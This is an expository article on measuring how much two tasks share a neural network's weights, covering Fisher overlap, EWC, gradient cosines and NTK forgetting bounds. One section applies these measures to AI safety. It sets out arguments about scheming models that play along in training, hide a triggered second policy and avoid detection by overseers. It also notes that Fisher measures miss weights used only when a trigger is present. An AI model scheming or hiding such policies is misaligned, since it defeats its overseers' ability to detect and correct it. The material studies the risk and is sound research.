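# Measuring how much two tasks overlap inside one neural network

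## Shared weights and the question of a hidden second policy

Task overlap is the extent to which two tasks use the same parts of one neural network. A task is a set of inputs together with the outputs a trainer wants for them, such as photographs of animals with the animals' names, or English sentences with their French translations. Large networks often learn many tasks using a single set of adjustable numbers. Researchers measure overlap mainly to predict whether teaching a network something new will damage what it can already do. Overlap also matters in AI safety, where some researchers ask whether a model could contain a second way of behaving that doesn't appear in ordinary use, and what the model would lose by containing it.

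### How a network computes and learns

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) builds up the neural network from a single unit. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. If x is the list of numbers leaving one layer and W is the table of weights leading to the next, the next layer produces f(Wx), where f is the activation function applied to each entry. If the graph of f were a straight line, two layers would reduce algebraically to one, as Hanada shows, and one layer cannot compute even "exclusive or", the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

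A trained network's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the numbers its units produce, change with every input. A layer's activations on a given set of inputs are its representation of those inputs. Two tasks can use the same weights and still produce quite different activations.

Training sets the weights. A loss function condenses the network's errors on a set of examples into one number. Where the outputs are quantities, a usual choice is half the average squared difference between the actual and the desired output. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

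w_i → w_i − ε · ∂L/∂w_i,

where L is the loss and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats until the slopes are almost zero. For a small enough ε, each step changes the loss by about −ε times the squared length of the gradient, so the loss falls. That guarantee covers only the loss that supplied the gradient. Nothing in the rule protects performance on a task whose examples are absent.

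One network holds two tasks when a single setting of its weights gives a low loss on both. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the tasks share an encoder, the layers that turn raw input into a representation, and each task has its own output layer. Language models usually lack even separate output layers. They use the same weights for translation, arithmetic and conversation, and only the input text indicates which task the user wants.

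### Interference, transfer and forgetting

Interference is a loss of performance on one task caused by learning or retaining another. Transfer is a gain on one task from having learned another. Forgetting is interference that appears when tasks are learned one after the other. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows common usage in calling forgetting "catastrophic" when performance on earlier tasks drops sharply. It also distinguishes forward transfer, when old knowledge helps with a new task, from backward transfer, when learning the new task improves an old one.

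Many papers call interference "negative transfer", but the term's meaning depends on the setting. According to *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), it means that conflicting tasks harm each other when a network learns them together. When the network learns them in sequence, it can mean either that old knowledge hinders new learning or that new learning erases old knowledge. In fine-tuning, which adapts a network already trained on a large body of general data, it means that some of the earlier knowledge harms the new task. A result about one of these harms may not apply to the others.

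Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured transfer and interference between human languages. They trained one language model on a single target language and recorded its loss after 42 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Then they trained a second model on an even mixture of the target language and one other, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. A bilingual model that needs twice as many tokens, 84 billion, scores zero, because it has seen the same 42 billion tokens of the target language and the other language neither helped nor hurt. At 63 billion the score would be +0.5, and at 105 billion −0.5. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with every other language in the comparison. On average, interference outweighed transfer even between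 languages that share a script, with a mean score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that do not. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of their 38-by-38 table from other training signals.

Interference also depends on capacity, or how much a network of a given size can learn and hold. Longpre and colleagues found that each added language raised the loss on the others, but less so in larger models. How fast capacity has to grow depends on what the tasks have in common. Tasks with statistically independent answers have nothing to reuse from one another, and Khan proves that a shared representation must grow in proportion to the number of such tasks to keep a fixed amount of information about each. Languages have more in common, because their speakers talk about many of the same things. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*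 (2026) gives a proof that logarithmic growth is enough to preserve the quality of the representation for languages, although its experiments still showed quality falling as languages were added. The two theorems concern different quantities and need not conflict.

Chen and colleagues describe forgetting as a collision, in which updates for new material overwrite parts of the network that old material still depends on. A trainer can isolate the new material in separate modules, which protects the old but tends to weaken transfer, or can mix old examples into the new training so that the network integrates the two. Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from fairly small networks trained from scratch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, reviews this evidence and notes that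 large pretrained language models forget less, though they still forget. Figures from small networks may therefore overstate how much a large model would forget.

### What a second policy might cost

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines models that perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. A scheming model might have a hidden second policy, which it can carry out but shows only under certain conditions. The input feature that switches on the second policy is its trigger, and researchers sometimes plant one deliberately to study the result. Carlsmith argues that scheming takes extra reasoning. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its other aims and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it also undermines its overseers in the meantime, it has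 to avoid getting caught. A model without such aims needs none of this reasoning, so on this argument, training that rewards efficiency should select against schemers. In a calculation Carlsmith calls hazy, a network with at most 10,000 serial steps per input uses ten of them to decide to play along, or about 0.1% of its compute.

A hidden second policy may require more running time, more weights, or both. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that a deceptive model must use more compute but need not be more complex, because what it works out about the trainer's wishes can be held in its activations instead of its weights. He expects training to favor deception overall, with speed the only respect in which deceptive models are at a disadvantage. Carlsmith allows that the extra reasoning may also take up weights or need additional machinery. Mallen and Shlegeris,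 in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, raise the related possibility that circuitry for situations that never arise in training gradually disappears, since a network without it is simpler. None of these arguments comes with a measurement of the extra resources used in a trained network. Measuring overlap is one way to look for extra demands on weights and activity. A second policy might use machinery that the main behavior needs anyway, compete with it for that machinery, or occupy otherwise idle parts of the network. Overlap measurements provide little information about the number of serial steps.

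### Five meanings of overlap

Researchers use "overlap" for at least five different things, and two tasks may overlap heavily in one sense and hardly at all in another.

Overlap can mean that the same weights matter to both tasks. To test this, one changes a weight slightly and measures how much the network's outputs on each task change. Fisher information is the standard measure of this sensitivity. It describes the network at its current weights and does not show whether the two tasks require the same value of a weight or opposite ones.

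Sharing weights can also mean that learning either task changes the same weights, which gradients can show. A weight may be important to both tasks and have a gradient of zero for both, because its current value already suits them. Where the gradients are not zero, they may point in the same direction, so that a step for one task helps the other, or in opposite directions, so that it hurts the other.

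A third group of methods compares activity instead of weights. They record a layer's responses to a set of inputs and measure how close together the inputs lie in that layer's representation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar this arrangement is in two representations, while canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds directions in the two representations that vary together. Two layers can have the same arrangement even if no unit in one matches any unit in the other.

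Probes can test for another kind of overlap, shared information. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the language of a sentence or the color of an object, from a representation. If probes can predict the facts relevant to both tasks from one layer, that layer contains information for both, though the network may not use it.

Finally, both tasks may depend on the same parts of the network. To test this, researchers use a lesion, meaning they switch off units or directions of activity and record which tasks get worse. In a model that answers questions in English and French, a probe might read a question's topic from one layer in both languages, while a lesion of certain units in that layer harms only the French answers. The two languages would then share information that a probe can read, but not all of the parts that produce an answer.

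### An example with three weights

A network small enough to solve by hand makes it possible to check each measure against a known answer. It has one output and three weights:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

Task A has inputs (a₁, a₂, 0), and task B has inputs (0, b₂, b₃), where a₁, a₂, b₂ and b₃ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output for task A is a₁ + a₂, which requires w₁ = w₂ = 1. The correct output for task B is s·b₂ + b₃, which requires w₂ = s and w₃ = 1. The two tasks need the same value of w₂ in the agreeing case, where s = 1, and opposite values in the conflicting case, where s = −1.

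The loss is half the average squared error. Since the entries are independent and have mean zero, the products of different entries average out to nothing, and what remains is

L_A = ½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

L_B = ½[(w₂ − s)² + (w₃ − 1)²].

Hanada writes the loss of any linear model of this kind as a quadratic function of the weights, whose curvature is the table of average products of the inputs, and shows that there is a single best setting when the loss curves upward in every direction. Task A's third input is always zero, so its loss is flat along w₃ and any value of w₃ works equally well. The same is true of w₁ for task B, so only w₂ affects both tasks.

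Suppose that all three weights start at zero and that gradient descent runs until the slopes vanish. Learning task A gives (1, 1, 0), and learning task B afterwards gives (1, s, 1). The losses along the way, and those from minimizing the sum of the two losses instead, are these:

| | Agreeing case | Conflicting case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on B before any training | 1 | 1 |
| Loss on B after learning A | 0.5 | 2.5 |
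| Loss on A after then learning B | 0 | 2 |
| Loss on each task after learning both together | 0 | 0.5 |

In the agreeing case, learning task A completes half of the learning needed for task B, which is forward transfer, and learning B afterwards does not increase the loss on A. In the conflicting case, learning A makes the starting point for B worse, and learning B then raises the loss on A to 2, twice its value before any training. Learning the two conflicting tasks together gives w₂ = 0, a compromise that solves neither task properly.

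The conflict comes as much from the network's size and form as from the tasks. The inputs show which task is under way, since the third entry is zero in A and the first is zero in B, but a linear model cannot use that fact to reverse the sign of w₂. A network with enough nonlinear units in a layer in between could treat x₂ differently in the two tasks and so perform both with almost no loss, though it would need extra weights. Hanada points out that, for such approximations in general, the mathematics guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

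## Fisher overlap and whether two tasks depend on the same weights

Fisher overlap measures how much two tasks depend on the same weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* to study networks trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that protects old tasks by limiting changes to the weights they depend on most. Both Fisher overlap and EWC use Fisher information.

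### Fisher information

Suppose that a network with weights θ gives each possible output y a probability p(y|x) when its input is x. A digit classifier, for example, produces ten probabilities, one per digit. Take the logarithm of one of these probabilities and find its slope with respect to a single weight θ_i. The slope is positive for some outputs and negative for others, and its average over the network's own probabilities is exactly zero. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents this cancellation. The result is the Fisher information of that weight:

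F_ii = average over x and y of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)².

The inputs x come from the task. Van de Ven (2025) stresses in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the outputs y come from the network's own probabilities, not from the correct labels. The labels affect the result only through the trained weights.

The full Fisher matrix F also has an entry F_ij for each pair of weights, which is the average product of their slopes. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

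Fisher information measures how much a small change in a network's weights changes its output distribution. If δ is the vector of weight changes and F is the Fisher information matrix, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about ½ δᵀFδ, or ½ Σ F_ii δ_i² when F is diagonal. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive this expression in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* and note that the error grows with the cube of the change. Among small changes of equal size, those along directions of high Fisher information therefore shift the outputs most, and *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) uses this fact to compare the layers of language models. At a minimum of the loss, Fisher information also gives the loss's curvature, as Aich (2021) derives in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, so the curvature can be computed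 from first derivatives alone.

We can treat the output of the network with three weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The slope of log p with respect to w_i is (y − f)x_i. For outputs y drawn from this distribution, (y − f)² averages 1, so F_ii is the average of x_i². Task A, with inputs (a₁, a₂, 0), has the diagonal (1, 1, 0), and task B has (0, 1, 1). The off-diagonal entries are zero because the inputs are independent.

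### Elastic weight consolidation

After a network has learned task A and reached the weights θ*, EWC trains it on task B with an extra penalty:

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ F_ii (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here F is the Fisher information for task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that are stiff for the weights that matter to task A and slack for the others.

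In the three-weight example with λ = 1, the penalty equals the loss on task A. Training on B with EWC therefore gives the same result as training on both tasks together, including the compromise at w₂ = 0 in the conflicting case. EWC can find weights that suit both tasks if such weights exist near the old ones, but it can't resolve the conflict if no weights suit both.

### The overlap score

To compare two tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues divide each Fisher matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, so that both have trace 1. They then compute

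d² = ½ tr(F₁ + F₂ − 2(F₁F₂)^½)

and report 1 − d² as the overlap. A score of 0 means that the two tasks depend on different weights, and a score of 1 means that one matrix is a multiple of the other. With diagonal matrices whose entries are f₁ and f₂, the traces add up to 2 and the score reduces to the sum of √(f₁f₂) over all the weights.

The paper also prints a second version of the formula, ½‖F₁^½ − F₂^½‖, which lacks a square on the norm. The difference matters. For two tasks with no weights in common the norm is √2, so the printed version would give an overlap of 0.29 where the correct one gives 0. Wi and Park (2026) repeat the slip in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*

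In the three-weight example, the scaled diagonals are (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). Only w₂ is nonzero in both, so the overlap is √(½ · ½) = ½. The score is the same whether the tasks agree or conflict, because neither matrix depends on s, the value of w₂ that task B needs. Fisher overlap correctly shows that the tasks share w₂, but we also need the direction of the gradients to tell whether the tasks help or harm each other.

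### Overlap by depth in the permuted-digits experiment

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built their tasks from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. When trained with ordinary gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the old one.

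EWC might have succeeded by dividing the network among the tasks, or by letting them continue to use the same weights. To find out which, the researchers trained a network with six hidden layers of 100 units each and computed the Fisher overlap of two tasks layer by layer. In one comparison, the tasks differed only in a central square of 8 by 8 pixels, about 8% of the image. In the other, the square was 26 by 26 pixels, about 86% of the image.

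Overlap was high at every depth for the small square, but for the large one it was low in the early layers and rose toward the output. Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain that the scrambling changes the inputs but not the ten labels. The early layers have to process two quite different arrangements of pixels, but once they have turned both into similar features, the same late layers can sort those features into digits. The explanation is plausible, but it would be stronger with a test that scrambled the labels and left the pixels alone, and the paper reports none.

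In the late layers, the tasks share weights with little loss of performance, since EWC networks in the same set of experiments performed well on both old and new scramblings. High overlap is therefore not a sign of interference by itself. The low overlap in the early layers may be partly a product of the training method, because EWC steers new learning away from weights with high Fisher information for the old task. Two tasks learned by ordinary gradient descent might not divide the early layers in the same way.

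### Noise in weights rated as irrelevant

The same paper directly tests whether Fisher information identifies the weights that matter. EWC had allowed one network to learn several Atari games in sequence, but it scored lower than separate networks trained on one game each. The researchers suspected that their estimates of each weight's importance were at fault, so they trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights and recorded its score. They published the results for Breakout and observed similar results in other games.

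Noise of equal strength on all weights did the most harm. Noise shaped by the inverse of the Fisher diagonal, which is stronger on weights with lower Fisher information, did less harm, so the diagonal does contain information about which weights are important. The third kind of noise was applied only to weights that, according to their Fisher information, had no effect on the output. It should have been harmless, but it lowered the score about as much as the inverse-Fisher noise did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their method was overconfident in rating weights as unimportant.

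One likely reason is that Fisher information describes only the effects of small weight changes. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, wx − 1) with w = 0.5 outputs zero for every input x between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to w is also zero, and so is the Fisher information. If w increases to 1.5, the unit responds to every x above two thirds. A second task that needed w = 1.5 would show no overlap with the first task on this weight, yet learning it could change the first task's outputs.

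A low Fisher overlap is evidence that small changes to one task's important weights would barely affect the other task. It doesn't establish that the tasks use separate mechanisms, or that one could relearn or remove either task without affecting the other. Also, a weight that matters only when a trigger is present will have zero Fisher information if none of the reference inputs contains the trigger.

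### Choices that change the number

Researchers compute Fisher information in several ways and often do not say which they used. Van de Ven compared five of them on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five two-class tasks that a network learns one after another. He ran every version of EWC 30 times, using the best λ for each.

| How the slopes enter the average | Final accuracy (%) |
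|---|---|
| Every class, weighted by the network's probabilities | 84.91 |
| The same, from only 500 inputs | 84.57 |
| One class per input, drawn from those probabilities | 83.77 |
| The correct class only | 83.28 |
| The correct class only, summed over 128 inputs before squaring | 83.38 |
| No EWC | 69.53 |

The exact calculation did best, and van de Ven recommends saving time by using fewer inputs instead of a cruder formula. Its lead of about 1.6 points over the cruder versions is modest, given standard errors of around 0.7 on each figure. On an easier benchmark made from MNIST, all five versions scored within 0.2 points of one another. The best λ, however, differed by orders of magnitude.

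Scaling both matrices to trace 1 removes differences in overall size, so these don't affect the overlap score. The score still depends on how each version distributes the total among the weights. Van de Ven measured accuracy, not overlap, so we can't tell from his results how much the score would change.

The version that uses only the correct class is called the empirical Fisher, as opposed to the true Fisher. It is common and takes little compute, but its values depend on how well the network already fits each example. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that it shrinks toward zero when a classifier is confident and correct, even for weights that the correct answer depends on. With two classes and other things equal, an example whose correct class gets probability 0.6 counts 1,600 times as much as one whose correct class gets 0.99.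 The true Fisher also declines with confidence, but its ratio is only about 24. An overlap score based on the empirical Fisher therefore mostly reflects the examples that the network fits poorly, including any with wrong labels. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to the size of each example's loss gradient and removes that factor. The change raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07) on ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark.

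In the three-weight network, the empirical Fisher would make the overlap depend on whether the tasks agree. After joint training in the agreeing case, every error is zero, so both matrices are zero and the score is undefined. In the conflicting case, the remaining errors all come from w₂. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the scaled diagonals become (¼, ¾, 0) and (0, ¾, ¼), and the overlap is ¾ instead of ½. The remaining errors cause this rise, since each task still depends on the same weights as before.

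Keeping only the diagonal introduces a different error. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and task A's inputs always have the form (a, a) while task B's have the form (b, −b). Task A's output then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, and task B's only on the difference w₁ − w₂. Training on B moves the two weights by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves their sum and task A's output unchanged. The full matrices correctly give an overlap of 0. But each task is equally sensitive to w₁ and w₂ individually, so the two diagonals are identical and give an overlap of 1. Rewriting the same network in terms of the sum and difference of its weights reduces the diagonal overlap to 0, so the diagonal score depends on the coordinates used for the weights.

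Dropping the off-diagonal entries can raise the overlap but never lower it. This is implied by a standard result in quantum information theory, where tr(F₁F₂)^½ is the fidelity of two states. One alternative to the diagonal is to keep a single direction that combines many weights. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) does this and reports that it works better than the diagonal when image generators learn tasks in sequence.

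Fisher estimates from few inputs are noisy, so even two separate samples of the same task will give an overlap below 1. That figure, rather than 1, is the ceiling against which to judge two different tasks. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) selected the weights with the lowest Fisher sensitivity for each of several tasks and found that the selections overlapped. If tasks share their least sensitive weights, they also share the more sensitive ones to some extent, so even unrelated tasks may score well above 0, and this baseline needs checking too.

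Fisher information also changes during training. Springer and colleagues studied fine-tuning that damages a language model's refusal of harmful requests. They proved that a training path can start at right angles to the directions in which refusal is sensitive and still bend into them, because the gradient changes direction along the way. Under their conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Low overlap at the start therefore doesn't guarantee low overlap later. As a shortcut for estimating Fisher information, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses the record of squared gradients that many training programs already keep. In EWC this record worked much better than treating all weights alike, but it covers a stretch of training rather than a single setting of the weights.

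### Fisher overlap in language models

Recent papers have applied Fisher overlap to language models, and they disagree about what a high score means. Wi and Park used Kirkpatrick's score to compare the original training text of RoBERTa-base, a text model with about 125 million weights, with the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Before computing the score, they split the model's weight matrices into components by singular value, which measures how strongly a component can amplify its input. Overlap was highest for the strongest components and fell steadily toward the weakest. Wi and Park interpret this as a sign that the new tasks can reuse the strong components largely unchanged.

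Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, treat high overlap as a danger because they wanted to delete facts about particular people from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, without harming its vision. For each person, they compared questions that require stored knowledge, such as where the person lives, with questions that the picture answers, such as hair color. Their "Fisher overlap" is the cosine between the two Fisher diagonals, which gives more weight to the largest entries than Kirkpatrick's score does. For the diagonals (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the cosine is 0.22 and Kirkpatrick's overlap is 0.6, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. Overlap was highest in the parts that process the image and lowest in the feed-forward layers of the language part, where Ko and colleagues then made their edits. The edited models kept more of their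 other abilities than models edited by other methods that also used no examples of what to retain. But the researchers chose the exact layers with another technique and added a training term that protects vision, so this result doesn't show how much the overlap score helped.

Neither paper tests whether pairs of tasks with higher overlap interfere more. Two others come closer, though both replace one of the two Fisher matrices with the change in weights that training produced. Springer and colleagues took the Fisher matrix of 100 safe answers and computed δᵀFδ, in compressed form, for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, δᵀFδ separated most of the datasets that made models more harmful from the benign ones. The exception was a selection of 100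 ordinary instructions, which raised a Llama model's rating from 1.11 to 3.70 although its overlap resembled that of benign data. Under LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, δᵀFδ did not clearly track harm.

*MixSD* (2026) separates the direction of the change δ from its size. It trained three Qwen3 models on new facts and measured how much ability they lost in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Its measure divides δᵀFδ by the squared length of δ and compares the result with the average over all directions. Across about 40 checkpoints per model, this measure correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, while the size of the change alone correlated at only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. The directional measure still leaves a third to two thirds of the variation in forgetting unexplained, and the test favored it because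 its reference inputs came from the same benchmarks used to measure forgetting.

In the three-weight network, the overlap of the two Fisher matrices is ½ in both the conflicting and the agreeing case, but the change in weights distinguishes them. In the conflicting case, learning B after A changes the weights by (0, −2, 1). With task A's Fisher diagonal (1, 1, 0), the predicted rise in the loss on A is ½ · 4 = 2, which equals the actual rise. In the agreeing case, the change is (0, 0, 1) and the predicted rise is 0, which is also correct. This calculation needs the weights from before and after the second task was learned, so someone who has only a finished model and suspects that it learned a second policy alongside its main behavior can't use it.

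## Gradient overlap and whether learning one task disturbs another

Before training on task B begins, researchers can use gradients to predict whether it will harm performance on task A. Unlike Fisher overlap, the gradients of the two losses show which direction each task would move a shared weight. These gradients apply only to the current weights, so the prediction may stop being accurate as training changes them.

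### Gradient cosine

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on the two tasks. One small step of gradient descent on task B moves the weights by −εg_B, which changes the loss on task A by about

ΔL_A ≈ −ε g_A · g_B.

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also helps A, and if it is negative, the step hurts A. Gradient cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients:

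cos(g_A, g_B) = g_A · g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, with 0 for right angles. Dividing by the gradients' lengths makes different networks easier to compare, but it discards those lengths, which also affect how much the loss changes.

In the three-weight network with all weights at zero, the gradients are g_A = (−1, −1, 0) and g_B = (0, −s, −1). Their dot product is s and each has length √2, so their cosine is +½ when the tasks agree (s = 1) and −½ when they conflict (s = −1).

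The cosine is undefined once the network has fully learned task A, because the gradient g_A is then zero. The first-order formula therefore predicts no change in A's loss in either case, but in the conflicting case, training on B raises that loss to 2 through second-order effects. After one small step on B in that case, w₂ has moved away from the value that minimizes A's loss, so g_A is no longer zero and the cosine is −2/√5, or about −0.89. It keeps that value for the rest of training.

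The same difficulty arises in a trained model that has learned both its ordinary behavior and a hidden second policy, because both gradients are close to zero and their cosine mostly reflects the remaining errors. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in simulated circuits that learn by adjusting resistors. As the second task's targets changed from identical to the first task's to opposite, the gradients went from aligned to opposed and forgetting increased. Between these extremes, the cosine varied more from one measurement to the next, partly because one of the gradients could be very small.

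Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether the dot product predicts forgetting in five Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on the test questions it got wrong, then checked which of the questions it had previously answered correctly it forgot. Among the correctly answered questions with a negative dot product, they compared the third with the most negative values and the third closest to zero. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the largest Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the questions with strongly negative values and 0.9% of those with weakly negative ones. Models forgot more of the strongly negative group in all 20 combinations of model and test, although in one the rates were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%. Since the dot product depends on gradient size, and a question that a model barely gets right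 tends to have a large gradient, some of this effect may come from uncertain answers instead of conflict between gradients.

Yang and colleagues also ran an intervention, which is stronger evidence. The dot product is a sum with one term per weight, and between 47% and 76% of the weights had negative terms. The researchers froze those weights and trained only the others. Ordinary training made the smallest Qwen model forget 21.4% of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly. With the conflicting weights frozen, it forgot none and learned just as many new answers. The method used gradients from the same questions the researchers used to measure forgetting, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how well the method would protect other knowledge.

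### Gradient subspaces and principal angles

A task's average gradient is a single direction, but each of its examples has its own gradient. The task's gradient subspace contains every direction formed by scaling and adding the examples' gradients.

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace has none left. If the columns of V_A and V_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of V_AᵀV_B. The average of the squared cosines is an overlap score from 0 to 1.

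The result depends on which gradients one uses. The loss gradient of an example is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output, so it is zero when the error is zero. The output gradient is usually nonzero even then, so a subspace built from output gradients remains defined after the network has learned the task. In the three-weight network, the output gradient for an input x is x itself, so task A's subspace is the plane of w₁ and w₂, and task B's is the plane of w₂ and w₃. The planes share w₂, which gives an angle of zero, and w₁ and w₃ are at right angles. The mean squared cosine is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = ½, whether or not the tasks agree.

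| | Agreeing case | Conflicting case |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine before any training | +½ | −½ |
| Gradient cosine after learning A | undefined | undefined |
| Subspace overlap, before or after learning A | ½ | ½ |
| Rise in the loss on A from then learning B | 0 | 2 |

For two random subspaces with r dimensions each in a network with p weights, the expected mean squared cosine is r/p, which is tiny for any large network. This baseline is probably too low for real tasks. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) computed a new task's gradient just before training on it began, and compared it with the singular directions of the already trained weight matrices. In the layers inspected, the blocks of each matrix that involved directions near the upper edge of the spectrum received 2.2 to 8.9 times the average gradient energy. The paper found this concentration in every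 hidden matrix of a small image classifier and a larger one, and in 71 of 72 in the language model GPT-2. If most tasks favor these directions, even unrelated tasks will overlap more than random subspaces would.

### The neural tangent kernel and the forgetting formula

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation makes it possible to calculate how far learning one task will change the outputs on another. It treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights:

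f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting point and φ(x) is the output gradient there. The network can still depend on its input in a complicated, nonlinear way, but φ(x) stays fixed throughout training. The kernel itself is the dot product φ(x) · φ(x′), which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used this approximation to derive a formula for forgetting. Write the output gradients for the source task S, the one learned earlier, as the rows of a matrix and factor it into U_SΣ_SV_Sᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V_S are the task's main directions in weight space, and the diagonal entries of Σ_S measure how strongly its outputs respond to movement along each of them. After training on one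 later task k, the outputs on task S have changed by

δ = U_S Σ_S (V_SᵀV_k) M_k ỹ_k,

and Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared length of δ.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The residual ỹ_k is the difference between task k's targets and the network's outputs before training on that task. The matrix M_k = Σ_k(Σ_k² + λI)⁻¹U_kᵀ converts this residual into a distance to move along each of task k's main directions, where λ sets the strength of weight decay, a penalty on moving the weights. The overlap matrix V_SᵀV_k converts this movement into movement along task S's directions and removes any part at right angles to them. Σ_S then scales what is left by the strength of task S's response in each direction, so movement along a direction with a weak response causes little forgetting. Finally, U_S distributes the change over task S's inputs without altering its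 total size.

The three-weight network is linear in its weights, so the formula holds exactly. After learning task A, the network has weights (1, 1, 0), and the residual on task B is (s − 1)b₂ + b₃. With λ = 0, fitting this residual changes w₂ by s − 1 and w₃ by 1. The overlap matrix keeps the change in w₂ and removes the change in w₃. Task A's outputs respond to w₂ with strength 1, so their mean squared change is (s − 1)², which is 0 in the agreeing case and 4 in the conflicting case. The loss is half the mean squared error, so task A's loss rises by 0 in the agreeing case and 2 in the conflicting case.

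For a single later task, the formula also gives a limit on forgetting in terms of the first principal angle θ₁:

‖δ‖² ≤ σ₁² cos²θ₁ ‖M_kỹ_k‖²,

where σ₁ is the largest entry of Σ_S. If the subspaces are at right angles, cos θ₁ is zero and there is no forgetting. If the residual is zero, there is none either, however much the subspaces overlap, because the network already solves the new task and training doesn't move the weights. The agreeing case has a residual, but none of it lies along the shared weight, so it too causes no forgetting. The bound misses this because it uses the total length of the movement and not its direction. Per example, it allows a squared change of 1 in the agreeing case, where the true value is 0, and 5 in the conflicting case, where the true value is 4.

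Overlap therefore makes forgetting possible but does not guarantee it. Doan and colleagues' claim that high overlap "implies high forgetting" is true only if the residual is large along the shared directions. Their definition of forgetting also counts any change in outputs, including an improvement on a task that the network had only partly learned. They extend the bound to several later tasks by adding one term per task, but this version can fail. If two later tasks each shift an output by 1 in the same direction, the total shift is 2 and its square is 4, but the two separate squares add up to only 2. Multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks corrects the bound.

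In an experiment on rotated digits, Doan and colleagues found that networks had lost less accuracy on the first task by the fifteenth task when the largest singular value of the overlap matrix was smaller. The pair of tasks was always the same, so differences in overlap came from the training method, and the result doesn't show how well the measure ranks different pairs of tasks.

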